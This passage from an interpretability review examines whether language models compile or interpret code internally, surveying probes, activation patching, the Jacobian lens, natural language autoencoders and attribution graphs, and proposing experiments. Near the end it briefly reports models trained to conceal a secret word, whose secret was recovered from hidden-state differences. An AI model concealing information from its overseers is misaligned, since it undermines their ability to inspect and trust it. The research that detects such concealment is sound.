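Interventions on such signals have mostly been disappointing. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising partly hidden text. Probes could tell passing programs from failing ones, and tests with small changes to the programs' meaning suggested that the probes detected more than style. But pushing the hidden states towards "correct" didn't reliably improve the code, while pushing them the other way made it worse. This damage is weak evidence that the models use the signal, since many disturbances can spoil a program.

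Campos and colleagues searched for a part of the hidden state that controls a model's verdict on whether its own code is correct. When they copied this part from one program's run into another's, the verdict usually changed to match. In some layers of gpt-oss, this worked more than 90% of the time. But when the programming language changed, a probe on the same part could barely predict whether the verdict was right, and did no better than a probe on a random part of the same size. A state can therefore control what a model says about a program without indicating whether the program works.

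The signal may also be better at detecting errors than at confirming correctness. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to break hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features that predicted errors had an F1 score of 0.82, while those that predicted correct code had only 0.50. F1 combines the share of errors detected with the share of flagged programs that are actually wrong. However, it depends on how common errors are. If 70% of the programs were wrong, flagging every program would also score 0.82.

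### Signals that point to a line

A few methods do give a bug's location. *Where's the Bug?* (2025) introduces the Bug Attention Probe, which is trained on programs labeled only by whether they contain a bug. The probe uses attention to combine the hidden states from all of a program's tokens, then predicts from the result whether there is a bug. Tokens that help with the prediction receive more weight, so the weights can rank the program's lines by how likely each is to be faulty. If the faulty line ranks highly, the hidden states at or near that line probably contain information about the fault, a link to the source that a reduced formula lacks.

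*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) estimates the probability that each line will need editing. One of its methods asks the model to give each line a number between 0 and 1. Defining a faulty line as one that needs editing is sensible, since several repairs can often fix the same program, but the fault's location then depends on which repair someone chose. In the running example, if an editor changed the last line to `return z * 1.5 - 1`, that line would count as the faulty one.

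In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to link errors to a model's internal computation. They had Gemma-2-2B, a small model, write solutions to simple problems in Python, Java and C++. For each line, they built an *attribution graph*, a map of the internal features active as the model wrote the line and how much each contributed to later features and to the next token. To build these graphs, they replaced the feed-forward part of each layer with an approximation that uses only a few features at a time, and recorded the approximation's errors as separate nodes.

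They then described each graph with a set of numbers, including how many features were active, how densely they were connected and how much of the computation the approximation had missed. A classifier used these numbers to predict whether the line was wrong:

| Language | AUC, trained on the same language | AUC, trained on another language | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.51 |
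| Java | 0.68 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.58 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.59 |

The classifier does locate faulty lines of code, at least in Python. But GPT-4o labeled each line, so the classifier learned to predict another model's opinion rather than the outcome of a test. The comparison methods all used the model's output probabilities or hidden states. None used plain features such as the line's length or whether it contained a condition, which might affect both the size of the graph and the chance of an error. The results across languages are too weak to suggest a universal signature of faulty logic, although He and colleagues interpret them that way.

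They also describe correcting a binary search in which the model had written `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, a mistake that can make the program loop forever. The researchers traced the error to a feature that they interpreted as "greedy matching". When they switched it off, the model wrote the correct line. This resembles the boundary-check repair that Monperrus imagines, except that the researchers already knew what the correct line was. This case study shows that such a repair is possible, but not how often it works or whether switching off some other feature would also have fixed the bug.

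None of these line-level signals is likely to come from running the program backwards. Working out that z should be 21 requires information from the last line, which subtracts 1, and in an ordinary transformer the hidden states at `z = y * 2` can't depend on a later line. CodeCircuit takes its measurements even earlier, while the model is still writing the line. A signal at the faulty line must therefore come from the text up to that point, such as an unusual pattern or a conflict with the task description. A conclusion reached by working backwards could appear only after the model has processed the rest of the program and has access to the intended output. Diffusion models are different because they can usually attend to later text as well.

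## Experiments that would support or refute the claim

Much of the evidence about how models represent variables and bugs comes from probes, but probes alone can't establish that a model compiles programs. The injectivity theorem implies that a model's hidden states almost always determine the exact text it has read. A powerful enough probe could therefore recover the code, run it, and correctly predict that the three-line program returns 13 for the input 4, even if the model had only stored the text. The same is true of any other property that can be computed from the code. Experiments therefore need to measure how easily a probe can read a property and test whether the model itself uses it.

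### Control tasks for probes

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the model's representations. They trained each probe a second time on a *control task*, which gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. The gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its *selectivity*. If a probe does well on both, its success on the real task is weak evidence about what the model encodes.

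A probe might calculate a program's result itself instead of reading it from the model, so the control should test whether the probe can learn a different calculation equally well. Suppose a probe is trained to read the 2 and the 5 of 2x + 5 from the hidden state after the last line. The same kind of probe can be trained to read the numbers the program would give if + and * traded meanings, in which case the three lines would reduce to 3x + 1. These numbers are no harder to work out from the text, so if the probe reads the ordinary ones much more accurately, the model has probably done some of the calculation. Jin and Rinard's changed robot commands served the same purpose. An untrained model with random parameters is another baseline, because its hidden states also determine the text.

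Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *From Brewing to Resolution*, for example, answers became readable many layers before the model could use them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of the information in hidden states, but they also urge care about what its presence proves.

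### Matching a model to a program

To test whether a model uses a particular program, researchers can match parts of the model to the program's variables. If the match is right, changing a part should have the same effect as changing its variable. This approach is called *causal abstraction*, and the usual test is to swap hidden states between two runs of the model.

Suppose a model computes (a + b) × c. In one run the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, so the sum is 3 and the output is 9. In another they are 4, 5 and 6, so the sum is 9 and the output is 54. If a hidden state holds the sum, moving it from the second run into the first should give 9 × 3 = 27. Neither original run outputs 27, so the model can't have got it by copying a finished result. A model could instead multiply a and b by c separately and add the products. That model would have no state for the sum, but moving its state for a × c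 from the second run into the first would give 24 + 6 = 30. These swaps can therefore distinguish two ways of computing the same function.

The running example is less suitable for this because each line uses only the result of the line before. Moving z from another run therefore produces that run's final answer, just as moving the final answer itself would. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports an arithmetic experiment with the same problem. Moving a hidden state from "add 10, then double" into "add 100, then double" mainly made the donor's final answer more likely, and the paper acknowledges that the state may have held only that answer. Moving the intermediate sum would have produced the same number, since both tasks end by doubling.

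A correct match also predicts when a swap should have no effect. In an example from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), changing the continent that a model associates with a place should change its answer about the continent but not its answer about the language. Similarly, changing z shouldn't change the output of a program that returns y. The paper takes its expected answers from the model's own behaviour, even on prompts the model gets wrong. This would suit programs well, because a model might compile 3x + 8 incorrectly as 3x + 7 and then use the result consistently.

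Passing such tests isn't proof. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), a model that runs a proposed algorithm must match it, but a match doesn't guarantee that the model runs it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which swaps states in models reading code, repeats a warning that a successful swap shows a causal contribution in one set-up but doesn't explain the whole computation.

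### Experiment 1: hide the code, then give new inputs

The model reads the code, followed by a stretch of neutral words. The experimenter then hides the code and asks for immediate answers on new inputs. The same stored state has to produce the correct answer for every input. If the code computes 2x + 5, for example, 4 should give 13, 10 should give 25 and 37 should give 79.

Christensen and colleagues have done about half of this. They hid descriptions and example programs, but then had the model write a program. Nobody seems to have hidden a program and then asked for its output on new inputs. The possible explanations predict different results:

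- *Compilation*: the model answers correctly on most inputs. If it also reduces the program, ten lines that amount to 2x + 5 should give it no more trouble than three.
- *Interpretation of a stored copy*: accuracy falls as the program gets longer or the neutral stretch gets shorter.
- *Recognition*: the model handles familiar functions, but after a small change to a constant it answers as if the constant were still the usual one.

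Falling accuracy on longer programs wouldn't distinguish a compiled form from a stored copy, because a compiled form that keeps every step would also get worse with length. Equal accuracy at very different lengths would be much stronger evidence of compilation, provided that the longer programs aren't already familiar to the model.

If the model fails only when the code is hidden, the neutral words hold no usable compiled state, but the code's own positions still might. A milder version of the experiment could test this by blocking attention to the code only in the early layers, where hidden states are closest to the plain text. Success would be weaker evidence, because later hidden states still contain a lot of information about the text.

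### Experiment 2: transplant a program

This experiment repeats the earlier swap between two programs, but with several inputs that were not in the donor run. The donor is again the version with `z = y * 3`, which computes 3x + 8, run on the input 4. The recipient is the original program.

| What the moved state contributes | Answer for 1 | Answer for 5 | Answer for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor's program | 11 | 23 | 32 |
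| The donor's finished answer | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 7 | 15 | 21 |

A stored copy of the donor's text would also produce the top row. The experimenter could test for this by asking the model to repeat the donor's code from the moved state. The experimenter could also use donors that compute 3x + 8 in different ways and check whether their states are interchangeable.

*Test, then Route* (2026), which studies conditional rules given in a prompt, has a useful way to score such transplants. It measures how far a transplant moves the model from the original answer towards the donor's:

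R = (D_patched − D_base) / (D_donor − D_base)

D is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers, so R is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the move is complete. A transplant counts as changing the answer only if the two answers together have at least 30% of the probability, which excludes transplants that merely break the model. For the input 5 in the table, D should compare 23 with 15, and D_donor should come from running the donor's program on the recipient's input.

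Researchers have done parts of this experiment. Christensen and colleagues moved states formed from code between prompts, but again to have the model write programs. McCoy and colleagues edited which function a piece of code called, and the model applied the new function to the same list. The late-layer transplant between looped and unrolled programs provides no evidence here, because both programs returned the same digit.

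A failed transplant rules out little if the experimenter has tried only a few places. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's planned rhyme by replacing its hidden state at the end of a poem's first line. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where other researchers had already located the plan.

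### Experiment 3: use one edit in both directions

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of whether a model runs its compiled form backwards. Using only output prediction at first, the experimenter collects hidden states for many programs that multiply by 2 and for matching programs that multiply by 3, then averages the difference. Adding this average to the hidden state for the running example should make the model answer as if the program were 3x + 8.

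Next, the experimenter adds the same edit to a prompt containing the program, its output of 17 and a question about which input produced it. The correct input is 6 for the original program and 3 for 3x + 8. Since the program comes first in both kinds of prompt, the edit goes into the same positions.

If the model uses one representation for both tasks, its answer should change from 6 to 3 about as reliably as its outputs changed before. If it has a separate representation for each direction, or recalls a known inverse, it should keep answering 6.

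The model could get a 3 without running a compiled program backwards in two ways. First, the edit may turn a stored "2" into a stored "3", which would affect anything the model does with the text. The experimenter can guard against this by estimating the edit from programs that say `y + y` and `y + y + y`, then applying it to one that says `y * 2`. Second, the model may search for the input by running the edited program forwards on several candidates. The experimenter can test for this by increasing the number of possible inputs from ten to a thousand. A search should become much less accurate, while subtracting 8 and dividing by 3 shouldn't become much harder.

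If the edit reliably changes the outputs the model predicts but never the inputs it finds, the edited part of the state plays no role in finding inputs. The two tasks might still share something else, such as the order of the operations, but this result would count heavily against the claim that the model inverts the same form it runs forwards.

### Experiment 4: repair a line inside the model

Activation patching can also test what a model's bug report depends on. The experimenter copies the hidden states at the line `z = y * 3` from a run on the correct program to the line `z = y * 2` in a run on the faulty one, then asks the model which line, if any, is wrong.

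The prompt should state the expected outputs after the code, and the experimenter should vary them. If the model checks the program against these outputs, its report should depend on both the line and the outputs:

| Expected outputs for inputs 4 and 1 | Report without the transplant | Report with the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 11 | Middle line is wrong | No fault |
| 13 and 7 | No fault | Middle line is wrong |

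A model that only recognises suspicious code would give the same report whatever the expected outputs were. Only hidden-state transplants at later layers would show that the model uses a processed form of the line, because replacing the hidden state before the first layer is equivalent to editing the text.

This pattern of reports wouldn't show whether the model reasoned backwards, because a model that ran the program forwards and compared the results would produce the same pattern. Working backwards from 20 requires the value 21 for z, which a model that only runs the program as written doesn't need to compute. Finding a 21 inside the model would therefore be evidence for backward reasoning if changing it also changed the report. The model could also reach 21 by trying a multiplier of 3, so the experiment should check whether the 21 or the 3 appears first.

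CodeCircuit's repair of a binary search comes closest to this experiment, but it changed code the model was still writing, not the model's report on finished code. If no transplant at the line affects the report, the model doesn't use the line's state when it answers. It may already have stored information about the mismatch at later tokens, so the experimenter would have to transplant those states too. The experiment also needs a model that can find the fault without written reasoning.

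### Experiment 5: use functions with no familiar inverse

All of these experiments should include invented functions, since a model may recall the inverse of a familiar one instead of working it out. A simple example is a run-length encoder that adds one to every count, so that "aaabb" becomes (a, 4) and (b, 3). Given that output, a model that recalls the standard decoder would return "aaaabbb", while one that inverts the code would return "aaabb".

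More unusual functions could combine random steps, such as reversing a list, swapping two entries and adding a different number to each entry. Every step should be easy to undo, and every output should come from exactly one input. The experimenter should keep only functions that the model runs forwards correctly without a chain of thought, so that a failure to invert them isn't just a failure to understand the code.

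Christensen and colleagues used invented algorithms but didn't test whether models could work out inputs from outputs. A negative result on that test would rule out more than a negative result from the other experiments, because the test doesn't depend on knowing where the model stores the state. A model that could run such algorithms forwards in one pass but not backwards would lack a general ability to invert programs in one pass, even if it had compiled them perfectly.

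### The Jacobian lens

Tools that translate hidden states into words could help researchers decide where to intervene. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that a hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, it measures how small changes to the hidden state affect the final layer at the same and later positions. It averages these effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ, then computes

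lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden state into scores for each token.

In an example very similar to the three-line program, Claude Opus 4.5 was given `( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7` and immediately answered 49. The lens showed 21 rising to the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, then 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 near the end. The researchers report that activation patching confirmed this order. The model seems to have worked through the expression step by step, as an interpreter does. To test for compilation, one could show it the three-line program without an input and check whether the lens lists 5, which appears in the reduced form 2x + 5 but nowhere in the code.

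The lens can also edit states. Exchanging "France" for "China" inside the model changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to match, which is the kind of reuse that the two-direction edit looks for. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Number words did poorly, which makes the lens less promising for experiments on arithmetic. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other form, or the lens's directions for numbers may not match the ones the model uses.

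The lens describes a part of the hidden state that accounts for at most 10% of its variation, though that part has a disproportionately large effect on some kinds of reasoning. Information can also affect the output without appearing in the lens. When a model continued a text with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, but numbers did appear when the model had to report a line's length. A missing 14 would therefore be weak evidence that the model never computed z. The lens names only single tokens and doesn't link them, so it could list 7 and 14 without showing which is y. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 notices a bug in code, but the example doesn't show how it found the bug.

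Two later analyses suggest further blind spots. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens favours features that change slowly and are closely tied to the output, so it might miss values that exist only briefly. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the lens's signal is concentrated on nearby tokens and a few positions. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, concludes that the method has found something significant, but warns that explanations made after the fact are easy to overinterpret.

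### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' *natural language autoencoder* describes a hidden state in sentences. One copy of the model receives the state in place of a word and writes a description. A second, shortened copy reconstructs the state from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and reconstructed states. The versions for three Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the states.

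A good reconstruction doesn't make the description true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state while wrongly describing what the state does. With code, a description that quoted the three lines word for word could allow an excellent reconstruction without revealing whether the model had compiled them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some quoting, along with many false details. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls such rewriting of the text the usual objection to such methods.

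The descriptions can still contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B guess facts such as a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text. They also gave the model maths problems to answer immediately and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible technique. The descriptions did so more often early in training, then less often, even though reconstruction kept improving.

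Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that these descriptions didn't help predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for the experiments above, which all depend on what the model would do with a different program or input.

Descriptions may be more useful for making edits. An experimenter could change "doubles" to "triples" in a description, rebuild the state from both versions and add the difference to the model's own state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and it worked about half the time. In another test, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" made a model much more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit may work like an extra instruction in the prompt, so its success wouldn't prove that the original description was right.

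In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the difference between two states. They compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original models, and recovered the word in most cases. The same method could describe the difference between a buggy line and its repaired version. A description like "multiplies by 3 instead of 2" would only restate the edit, but "now matches the expected output" would suggest where to intervene. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that their descriptions can't reveal the algorithm a model uses.

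### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which CodeCircuit used to predict faulty lines of code, are better suited to studying algorithms because they trace how one internal feature contributes to the next. Šekrst and Geld describe an example in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced the "Texas" feature with a "California" one, the model answered "Sacramento".

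For programs, researchers could draw one graph for getting from 4 to 13 and another for getting from 13 to 4. If both graphs included the same features at the code's tokens, those features would be good candidates for the two-direction edit. The main weakness is that each graph describes an approximation of the model. Testing the features on the original model, as in the Dallas example, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Each graph also takes a lot of human work and covers only one prompt.

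Researchers can check the tools against one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model output 491. Descriptions of its hidden states suggested that it had computed the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question.

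### When two explanations are the same

Researchers might still disagree about whether a model compiles a program or interprets it very quickly. Sun and Toneva cite work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. They therefore compare two models directly, without first describing what either does. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

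To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. They then check whether a network's hidden states resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. Each round makes this comparison once from each side. If s is the number of times the network's own variant is at least as close, over n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

Two networks that work the same way should each win about half the time, so s/n and the score are both close to 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

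One test of the score used transformers built by hand to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four designs sorted the numbers and two counted them. Pairs of networks with the same design scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On a task about completing sentences with the right name, the score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families, which agreed with earlier studies of their circuits.

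A similar comparison could test for compilation. Researchers could build some small transformers that merge a program's lines before the input arrives and others that run the lines one at a time, then see which group a trained network resembles. They would not have to guess where the trained network keeps its state. But the method requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter for the task, and nobody knows this for a large model reading code. The result also depends on the chosen level of description, because Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to it. If the description leaves out when each part of the work happens, a compiled program that keeps all three steps could count as equivalent to an interpreter that runs them.
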